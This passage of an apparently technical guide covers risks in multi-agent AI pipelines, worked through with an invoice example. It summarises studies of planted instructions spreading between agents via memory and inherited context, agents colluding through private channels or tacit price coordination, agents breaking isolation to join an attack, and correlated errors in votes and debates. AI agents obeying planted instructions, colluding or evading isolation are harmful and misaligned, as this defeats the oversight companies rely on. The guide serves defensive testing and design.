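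Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the second robot from taking part, but the first still followed the text in its observations. The robots still shared a memory, and an instruction tailored to spread through it entered the second robot's memory in all five runs, appeared in its stated reasoning in four and affected its actions in one.

The study covers 252 runs, but most involve a single robot, and each multi-robot condition has only five runs. A result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 48 per cent. When Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the two-robot test, the second robot took part in only three of five runs. The results also come from one small model, one kitchen and teams of at most three, and they don't cover agents that each run on their own model and communicate by message.

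A planted instruction can also spread through the context a subagent inherits from its parent. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, gave a main agent in OpenClaw a harmless rule to read out a certain file whenever a certain word came up. The main agent then started a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the rule, but it read out the file when the word came up. The vulnerabilities the researchers found also appeared with five other models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent with a prompt written for its role, so an instruction passes only if the parent includes it.

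Inheritance also makes a planted instruction harder to remove, because each subagent keeps the copy it received when it started. Deleting the instruction from the parent leaves it active in every existing subagent. Cai and colleagues show that these routes exist but report no success rates. Agents would probably resist a harmless rule less than a harmful one.

### What defences cost in cooperation

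Making agents more suspicious can stop an instruction without removing any links between them, but suspicious agents may also refuse legitimate requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and an engineer who controlled a robot. After the team had started work, the researchers sent one of the other five agents an instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. They tested five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, with 36 runs for each combination of model and defence.

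Two of the defences were safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract the spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a different malicious request safely. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing the request, and in the active one it also remembered warning other agents.

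To measure cooperation, the researchers gave six odd but harmless requests to each of 30 agents from ordinary runs. The table shows averages across the five models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

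The active vaccine cut explosions from 23.3 to 10.0 per cent of runs without measurably reducing cooperation. The safety instructions reduced explosions about as much, within the margin of error, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 26 to 35 percentage points. The passive vaccine's small benefit could have been due to chance. The "tax" in the title therefore applied to the instructions and not, on average, to the vaccines.

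The averages hide large differences between models. With either safety instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7 per cent to 26.1 per cent with the passive instruction and 16.7 per cent with the active one. The instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, reducing its share of runs without an explosion from 86.1 per cent to 72.2 and 66.7 per cent. On GPT-4o mini, the passive vaccine did not increase this share, while the active one raised it from 50.0 to 86.1 per cent.

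These percentages measure only the final harm, so a run counts as safe even if the instruction reached most of the team, as long as nobody started the reaction. Peigné and colleagues did find that the defences also reduced the number of messages from compromised agents, by up to 2.8 with GPT-4 Turbo. Their measure of cooperation is indirect, because a team's willingness to accept odd requests may not reflect how well it works together. They also tested only one kind of laboratory, one harmful goal and 12 simple attacks. The active defences also complicate isolation, because cutting links to stop an attack can prevent the agent that noticed it from warning the others.

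### Counting hops in the invoice pipeline

A simple calculation shows how topology affects the risk. Suppose the Reader has already obeyed a planted instruction, and each link carries free text and has a 0.3 chance of passing the instruction on in working form. The figure is only illustrative. If every hop is independent, the chance that the instruction survives a route of *h* hops is

*P* = 0.3<sup>*h*</sup>

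In the chain, the instruction takes five hops to get from the Reader to the Payer, through the Extractor, Matcher, Checker and Approver. Through an orchestrator it takes two, and in a mesh it takes one, because the Reader can write to the Payer directly. The table shows the same calculation with the lowest and highest rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for a further hop.

| Chance per hop | Chain (five hops) | Orchestrator (two hops) | Direct link in a mesh (one hop) |
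|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24% | 9% | 30% |
| 0.74 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 0.96 | 82% | 92% | 96% |

At 0.3 per hop, the chain is more than a hundred times safer than the direct link, but at 0.96 it is hardly safer. Long routes therefore protect the Payer only if each agent along the way is fairly likely to stop the instruction, or if the messages have too little room to carry it.

In the mesh, the instruction could also reach the Payer indirectly, through any of the four other agents. Including these two-hop routes raises its chance of getting from the Reader to the Payer from 30 to about 52 per cent, and longer routes raise it further. Whether an infection keeps growing across a large network depends on how many agents each infected agent can reach.

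Even a very small chance per attempt matters if the attacker can try often. If each planted instruction that the Reader obeys has an independent 0.24 per cent chance of reaching the Payer, 300 of them would give the attacker slightly better than even odds of reaching it at least once.

### Why real hops are not independent

Agents often run on the same model, so an instruction that works on one is more likely to work on the next. Suppose half of planted instructions have a 0.5 chance of passing each hop and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of surviving all five hops is about 1.6 per cent, more than six times the earlier figure. In the extreme case, where 30 per cent of instructions work on every agent and the rest work on none, the chain offers no more protection than a direct link.

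The retries in the *AgentWorm* trials show this kind of dependence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 54 per cent of first attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, about 90 per cent of attacks would have succeeded within three attempts, but only 78 per cent did. With GLM-5, 48 per cent succeeded on the first attempt and 56 per cent within three, compared with the 86 per cent expected from independent attempts. Attacks that failed once were likely to fail again, as one would expect if some combinations of instruction and model work reliably and others hardly ever do.

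Errors that agents introduce themselves show a similar gap. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports how often invented facts got past the checks between four agents. Multiplying the three escape rates, 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893, predicts that 10.6 per cent of the errors would survive, but 16.2 per cent did. Dependence between hops can also reduce the spread. Instructions that agents have to rewrite may weaken with every hop, so a rate measured on the first hop can be too high for the fifth.

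Shared memory is a larger problem for the calculation because it can shorten the route. If the Reader can write to the supplier notes and the Payer reads them, the instruction can skip the four agents in between, which reduces the five hops on the designer's diagram to one. At a chance of 0.3 per hop, the probability that the instruction reaches the Payer rises from 0.24 to 30 per cent.

The Payer may also read the notes more than once, and the instruction could succeed each time. If the Payer consults them for ten payments and each reading independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because the same model will often react in the same way to the same text, but it can't fall below the chance for a single reading.

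### Measuring spread on a copy of the pipeline

A tester can replace the invented 0.3 with measured rates by planting a harmless instruction, such as one to add a certain code word to every output. Only the Reader should receive it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses this design in 300 runs of a four-agent pipeline on GPT-4o-mini. Because the planted material enters only at the first agent, any trace of it in a later agent must have arrived through a message, a tool result or shared state.

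The tester should record separately whether each agent repeated the instruction, stored it or acted on it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) offers a useful standard, which counts an agent as infected only if its files contain both the planted idea and directions likely to make the agent spread it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that propagation can happen through shared state that visible messages do not reveal, so the tester has to search the supplier notes, files and database entries as well as the messages.

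Rare successes are hard to measure from end to end. If the code word never reaches the Payer in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, more than ten times the 0.24 per cent in the example. Planting the instruction at each agent in turn gives better estimates of the success rate for each hop. Comparing the product of these rates with the rate in complete runs shows how much the hops depend on one another.

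The same method can estimate the risk of adding the link from the Reader to the Checker, which in the earlier example saved the company from about five misread invoices a year. Adding that link to the chain opens a three-hop route to the Payer. At 0.3 per hop, the chance that an instruction reaches the Payer rises from 0.24 per cent to about 2.9 per cent. If the Reader obeyed ten planted instructions a year, the company could expect roughly one extra diverted payment every four years. On these figures, the link is worth keeping if five misread invoices cost the company more than about a quarter of what one diverted payment costs.

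## Judging whether agents could collude

A planted instruction needs an attacker, but agents can collude without one. In the invoice pipeline, the Checker and the Approver are the pair to worry about, because a bad payment normally goes through only if both let it pass.

The two agents could clear bad invoices together in three ways. An employee who can edit their prompts might tell them to pass anything from a friend's company. The agents might agree to it themselves if they have a private channel. Or, without exchanging a message, they might adjust to each other's decisions until neither checks much. Strict control over prompts guards against the dishonest employee, and reading or closing the channel guards against a private agreement, but neither stops agents from adjusting to decisions they can both see.

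### Giving two agents a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks in which a team is supposed to cooperate. Some agents had orders to collude, and others merely had the opportunity. In the scheduling task, agents with partly private calendars choose meeting times that suit as many people as possible. In the ticket task, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims one job from a shared list, and the team loses points if two agents claim the same job. In the hospital task, some agents schedule patients for their departments, and another, the resource provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. The agents talk for several rounds before they act.

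Because each task has an explicit scoring formula, the researchers could calculate what an agent would have earned by choosing differently. They measured collusion in actions by regret:

regret of an agent = best reward it could have had, given what the others did − reward it received

advantage of a pair = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the two agents in a pair each missed out on 1 point and their colleagues each missed out on 4, the pair's advantage is 3. A separate model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. On a sample of 36 transcripts, it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

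In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on ten random versions of a task, twice each. In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In other runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint about what to use it for. In a third set, the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The table shows how many models changed compared with the control runs.

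| Change from control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased | 57.89% (11 models) | 78.95% (15 models) |
| Collusion score rose by at least one point | 10.53% (2 models) | 78.95% (15 models) |

The 57.89 per cent figure, 11 of 19 models, is less alarming than it looks. If the private channel made no difference, about half the models would still show some gain by chance, and 11 or more would do so about 32 per cent of the time. Fifteen or more would do so only about 1 per cent of the time, so the effect of the instruction is much harder to attribute to chance.

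The significance tests in the paper's appendix show the same pattern. Across the 19 models, the private channel alone raised the pair's advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. It raised the collusion score by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The private channel therefore reliably changed what agents wrote, but the experiment did not show an effect on their actions.

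Even the change in the messages may be fairly innocent. In one example, an agent privately tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests they avoid duplicates. On the public channel, that would count as good teamwork. On one of the scales GPT-5.4 used, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

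Some models may still be exceptions. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they picked the model for its large gain in the first experiment. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones.

Agents also seem willing to accept a private channel. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered one to agents in two games where players compete for points. The offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players, and ten of the twelve models accepted it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but under neutral wording Claude accepted the same channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58 per cent of the time. A model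 that refuses to collude in a test may be reacting to the description, so the reviewer should repeat the test in the plain language that a real system would use. The games also gave agents a reason to want an advantage, which a well-designed pipeline should not do.

### Agents that plan to collude but don't

Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" for cases where agents agree to collude in their messages and then choose ordinary actions. In the ticket task, agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct had orders to collude but gained little from it. To check whether other agents were claiming the best jobs first, the researchers let the colluders choose first. The colluders still gained little, even though better jobs were available.

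Agents can also break their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by the safety company Andon Labs in which three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

A monitor that reads only messages would flag both cases, although the first plan did little damage and the second soon broke down. Checking only outcomes would miss the planning, which might succeed with a more capable model. The reviewer of the invoice pipeline therefore needs to compare messages with outcomes, for example by checking whether the Approver's decisions on a supplier changed after the Checker sent a message about that supplier.

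### Agents that control shared resources

How much a pair can gain depends heavily on the agents' roles. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some pairs to favour themselves without hurting the team's results. Pairs that included the resource provisioner had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08, where 0 is the best possible outcome. Pairs of ordinary departments scored 0.20 to 0.32, because they could do little for each other.

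The team's overall results were about as good with a colluding provisioner as with honest agents, so a manager watching only those results would have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers instead told such pairs to damage the team and accept worse results themselves, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. These runs used only five random versions of the task, but the difference between the roles is large.

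In the invoice pipeline, the nearest equivalent to the provisioner is any agent that can edit the supplier notes or the purchase-order database. If the Extractor can edit purchase orders, it can change one to match a false invoice, and the Checker may then find nothing wrong. An agent that can edit these records deserves closer monitoring than one that can only read them.

### Two countermeasures

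Nakamura and colleagues tested two ways of limiting collusion. One, used in the ticket task, was a monitor that read the private channel and reported any secret coordination on the public one. Over 40 versions of the task, the monitor reduced the average advantage of pairs told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42. The size of the reduction is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 6.06, but the interval excludes zero. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so this protection does not necessarily require a stronger model.

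The other countermeasure was a reliable record that no agent could alter. In the scheduling task, colluding agents falsely claimed that a colleague was away all week, and other agents accepted the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers gave every agent a record of the colleague's true availability, the claim was accepted in none of the 40 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. An invoice pipeline could use the same idea by letting the Approver look up a supplier's bank account in a record that no other agent can edit, instead of relying on what the Checker reports.

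### Checking that isolated agents are isolated

A monitor can read a private channel only if the designer knows that the channel exists, and designers cannot safely assume that they know about every channel. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

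The experiments with pairs give little idea of what groups of that size might do. The incident does show that agents may be able to communicate even if the designer's diagram shows no link between them, so their isolation has to be tested. For the invoice pipeline, a tester can list every service, file store and database that two supposedly isolated agents both use. The tester can then reuse the code-word test for planted instructions, but ask one agent to get the word to the other by any permitted means. New tools can open new routes between agents, so the test needs repeating whenever the system changes.

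### Coordination without messages

Even if the tests find no hidden route and the designer has closed every message channel between the Checker and the Approver, the two can still coordinate if each sees what the other decides. Economists call this tacit collusion when competing firms do it, and experiments with pricing agents show that language models do it too. In one example, Anthropic's sellers matched each other's prices through a public listings board.

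Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. In a version of the paper updated in August 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Over the last 50 rounds, the agents charged an average of 1.79, whereas ordinary competition would have led to a price of 1.47 and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

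Part of the explanation is that the agents avoided price wars. In the original experiment with GPT-4, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the markup a monopolist would charge. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the next price by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but the content of the sentence must have mattered because prices moved in opposite directions. The agents also tended to lower their prices after the competitor did, which punishes price cuts and discourages them.

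The effect varies with the model and the prompt. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the prompt that had produced the highest prices with GPT-4, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent under a prompt that mentioned the benefits of undercutting. Garra then found that a warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Simulated legal damages, which made overcharging less profitable, brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them further.

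Whether agents can collude also depends on what they can observe. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two agents told to value future profits charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. When one agent had less access to the other's past prices, the figure fell to 7 per cent. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, at 21 per cent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, likewise found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw a full history, including their rivals' prices. Agents that received only summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. Those agents also set prices differently and updated them less often, so the missing information may not fully explain the difference.

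The Checker and the Approver work for one company, so unlike rival sellers they have no built-in reason to collude, but the company would give them one if it scored both on how many invoices they clear. By analogy with the pricing results, changing the score should work better than adding a warning to their prompts. For example, the company could audit a random sample of paid invoices and score both agents on the mistakes it finds. It could also hide the Approver's past decisions from the Checker, but the Checker would then lose one way to learn which of its warnings were wrong.

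Agents may coordinate even without seeing each other's decisions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of focal points, choices that stand out so clearly that parties settle on them independently. The Checker and the Approver might each decide that an invoice below 1,000 euros needs only a quick check, particularly if they run on the same model.

### Questions to ask about each pair

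Six agents form 15 pairs, and a reviewer can go through them with the same questions:

- Could these two agents cause serious harm without a third agent or a person having to agree? If the Payer acts on any invoice that the Checker and the Approver have passed, those two could, and they should come first in the review.
- Would either agent score better from an outcome that the company doesn't want?
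- Who can edit both agents' instructions, and would anyone else notice a change?
- By what routes can one agent's output reach the other, and has anyone tested the routes that are supposed to be closed?
- Does anyone read the messages between them and compare them with what the agents then do?
- What can each agent see of the other's past decisions, and which mistakes would it miss if it could not see them?
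- Does either agent control a record or resource that the others rely on, and can they check it against a source that neither agent in the pair can alter?

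## Checking whether agents would make the same mistake together

The Checker and the Approver can both pass a bad invoice without coordinating, because they misjudge it in the same way. They may share a model, a configuration or a source document, or have similar training data. Or one agent may have adopted the other's mistake when they exchanged views. Isolating the agents reduces the errors that come from exchanging views, but not those that come from what the agents have in common.

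### What correlation does to a majority vote

A common protection against individual mistakes is to ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents each get 10 per cent of invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong on the same invoice is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.86%

Now suppose that, with probability 0.5, all five share one outcome, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they err independently. The majority's error rate becomes

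0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.86% ≈ 5.4%

The vote now removes less than half of the errors instead of more than nine-tenths. Adding agents hardly helps, because the shared outcomes alone account for five percentage points of the error rate.

The usual measure of how far two agents err together is the correlation of their errors:

*r* = (*P*<sub>both</sub> − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agents' error rates, and *P*<sub>both</sub> is the share of cases that both agents get wrong. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they get exactly the same cases wrong. In the five-agent example, every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

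The correlation between each pair of agents is not enough to predict how often a majority will be wrong. Suppose agents A, B and C process the same 100 invoices. A and B make the same mistake on five of them, A and C on another five, and B and C on five more. Each agent is wrong on 10 invoices, but the majority is wrong on 15. Each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.44. If all three agents had instead shared their outcomes at once, as in the five-agent example, the same correlation would have produced about six majority errors. A tester therefore has to count the majority's errors directly.

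Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose reaching an industrial standard of 3.4 errors per million by having several agents vote on each small step of a task. They give an upper bound on the majority's error rate when every agent has error rate *p* and every pair has correlation *r*:

majority error ≤ (1 − *r*) × *P*<sub>ind</sub> + *r* × *p*

*P*<sub>ind</sub> is the majority's error rate if errors are independent. Patel and colleagues conclude that 11 agents with a 5 per cent error rate could meet the standard even at a correlation of about 0.99.

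Their own bound contradicts this. With no correlation at all, the 11 agents would produce about 5.8 majority errors per million, which already misses the target. At a correlation of 0.99, the bound is about 49,500 per million, almost the error rate of a single agent. Solving the bound for the largest tolerable correlation gives

*r*<sub>max</sub> = (target − *P*<sub>ind</sub>) / (*p* − *P*<sub>ind</sub>)

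This value is negative for 11 agents and about 0.00005 for 13. The formula printed in the paper equals one minus this value, so its result is close to 1.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between agents from different model families. With 13 such agents, the bound allows about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target. The true rate could be lower, since the bound is a ceiling, or higher, because the proof assumes that agents share their outcomes all at once. Agents A, B and C, whose errors overlap in pairs, exceed the bound by a wide margin.

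### Errors from a common origin

Long before AI agents existed, software engineers tested whether separately written programs would fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were highly reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some cases were hard for everyone, so programmers who worked separately still made mistakes on the same ones.

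Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. This excludes agreement that arises because both models are often right. The table compares this rate with random choice among the wrong answers, then gives the change associated with three features of a pair.

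| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, models' accuracy mattered much more than their developer in whether they made the same mistakes. A company that picks the two best models from rival developers may therefore get less variety than it expects. The comparison with chance somewhat overstates what the models have in common, because question writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others. Accurate models also have fewer errors to share.

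The same tendency weakens one agent's check on another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high because wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's developer.

Different models can also fail together because they read the same material. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta judge the outcomes of 1,189 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Each model alone was right 81 to 82 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time, but it was right only 82.9 per cent of the time. The correlations between the models' errors ranged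 from 0.53 to 0.69. All three were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven expected from independent errors.

For each question, the three models received the same packet of up to ten web sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in a certain season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. A fourth model given those sources would probably have answered no too. In the invoice pipeline, a second reader that runs on a different model will still accept a forged bank account if it sees only the forged invoice.

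### Errors from exchanging views

In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often for several rounds, before they vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the first answers, using five copies of the same small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote without debate averaged 76.9 per cent accuracy, against 73.8 for the best form of debate and 72.1 for a single agent. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4, 69.9 and 62.0 per cent.

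They explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and chooses an answer in proportion to its tally. When a peer gives an answer, the agent adds one to that answer's tally. Suppose an agent has a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that it is right 60 per cent of the time, and it hears from a peer that is also right 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of being right rises to 7/11 if the peer is right and falls to 6/11 if the peer is wrong. On average, nothing changes:

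0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. Debate may push a particular group towards the right answer or away from it, but the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Meanwhile, their answers grow more alike, so the final vote has fewer independent errors to cancel out.

The model's agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so it leaves out what debate is supposed to add. Choi and colleagues also tried a rule under which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. With this rule, debate beat voting, with average accuracy of 82 to 84 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. No real system could apply the rule without already knowing the answers, but the result suggests how much debate could gain if agents recognised correct arguments. Debate sometimes beat voting without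 the rule. On medical questions, agents with assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist were right 84.2 per cent of the time after debating and 82.4 per cent when they only voted.

All the agents in these experiments saw the same question and the same facts, so they could share only opinions and arguments. Discussion helped much more in the HiddenBench groups, where each member held facts that the others lacked. An exchange is more likely to be worth its risk when it gives the receiver new evidence.

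Kota also tested a debate, which was right only 76.1 per cent of the time, and attributes the fall of almost seven percentage points to confident models that talked others out of correct answers. But the models changed only 88 answers after reading one another's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers is too small to explain the fall, so most of it must have come from differences in the first round, before any exchange.

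Experiments on conformity measure how often an agent gives up its own answer for a wrong one. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3 per cent of trials, or 6.7 per cent when told to reason before answering. The rate was 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when they were outsiders. Even when the group names were meaningless, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong blue majority in 16.4 per cent of trials and a wrong green one in 4.2 per cent.

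People conform much less when even one other person gives the right answer. For the models in the study by Soffer and colleagues, a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's group and the correct dissenter was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. Telling agents which other agents run on the same model could therefore make it harder for a dissenting agent to correct them. All the majorities were wrong, so the study did not test whether models also ignore a correct majority of outsiders.

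*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measured how a common origin and exchanging messages affected the same panel. Six open-weight models judged whether content was harmful, first alone and then after reading a message from six simulated peers. The table shows how often they wrongly flagged harmless content.

| What the reviewers saw | Average reviewer | Majority of six | Majority if errors were independent |
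|---|---|---|---|
| The content alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Peers who wrongly called it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the majority made more than twice as many false alarms as independent errors would have produced, which shows the effect of common origin and of content that is difficult for every reviewer. In the last row, the message made most reviewers wrong most of the time, so the majority vote was wrong even more often than the individual reviewers. All six models flagged "What's the best way to gut a fish?", which each had called safe when judging alone. The majority's error rate in that row matches the prediction for independent errors, so a tester who looked only for extra correlation would have missed the problem.

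These rates come from small models and scripted peers. Newer OpenAI models varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini changed 12 to 58 per cent of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset. The reviewers followed a push towards "unsafe" about 75 per cent of the time, but a push towards "safe" only 17 per cent of the time. If a panel of Checkers behaved this way, a misleading message would mostly delay honest suppliers.

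Hiding who said what would not remove the effect. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), also by Hu and Qu, six small models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers after seeing a wrong answer repeated six times with no speaker named, compared with 10.3 per cent when only asked to check again. That rate is far above the one Soffer and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the repeated answer was always the alternative the model had ranked most likely. Repeating the right answer corrected 63.1 per cent of wrong ones. In the invoice pipeline, a wrong amount may appear in the Extractor's record, the Matcher's note and the shared supplier notes. The Checker may treat these as three confirmations even though they all come from one misreading.

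### Whether sparser groups find the truth more often

In a related study from the philosophy of science, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman simulated groups of researchers choosing between an old medical treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better, sees some colleagues' results and updates the probability that the new treatment is superior. If everyone returns to the old treatment, nobody gathers more evidence about the new one.

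In his example, four researchers give the new treatment a 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent chance of being better. It is better, but the two who try it both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic puts the chance at 46 per cent, and they permanently abandon the better treatment. If she had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 56 per cent and continued testing.

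Zollman then compared a ring, in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results, with a complete network, which is linked like a mesh. Researchers in the ring settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Across all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable but slower.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this benefit appears only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman had set the success rates of the old and new treatments at 50 and 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the complete network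 succeeded in 99.12 per cent of simulations and took an average of 20 rounds. The ring succeeded in all of them but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Sparse links therefore help when the group is small, the samples are small and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or requiring more data before anyone abandons it. These remedies keep several options under test without withholding good evidence.

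Agents that process invoices seldom face Zollman's problem, because new invoices keep arriving whatever the agents believe. The problem could arise if several Checkers chose which fraud checks to run. If a useful check happened to find nothing for a month, they might all drop it and never learn that it was useful. The company could require one Checker to keep running that check while all of them continued to share their results.

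### Answering alone, then exchanging views

A tester can separate the effects of common origin from those of exchange by recording each agent's answer before and after it sees any other agent's answer. Suppose two Extractors read the same 1,000 test invoices, and the tester knows the correct record for each. The figures below are invented.

| Invoices out of 1,000 | Alone | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
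| First Extractor wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Second Extractor wrong | 50 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 27 |
| Both wrong with the same record | 12 | 26 |

When the two Extractors worked alone, they were both wrong on the same 20 invoices, and the correlation between their errors was 0.42. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about two invoices. Since they had not communicated, the excess must come from their common origin or from invoices that are hard for any reader. After the exchange, each Extractor was more accurate, but the correlation rose to 0.90.

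The higher accuracy can be misleading. A program that holds an invoice for human review whenever the two records differ would miss 12 shared mistakes before the exchange and 26 after it. The number of invoices it holds with at least one wrong record would fall from 58 to seven. The exchange saves a person from reviewing 51 invoices but lets 14 more shared mistakes through.

The company can avoid much of this loss by controlling when the Extractors communicate. Each Extractor submits its record before it can read the other's, and the program compares the two. Only then do the Extractors discuss the invoices, and only those that were held. They should share evidence, such as the currency format or the line items, before their conclusions. The program keeps the original records so that the initial disagreement stays on file even if the Extractors later agree.

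Kota's results support treating early disagreement as a warning. When the three models agreed without communicating, they were right 88.3 per cent of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8 per cent of the time. In the debate version, when the models agreed only after reading one another's reasoning, they were right 56.9 per cent of the time. These questions were harder to begin with, but the discussion had not made the agreed answers trustworthy. If the Extractors first disagree on an invoice, it should therefore go to a person or be checked against another source, even if they later settle on one record.

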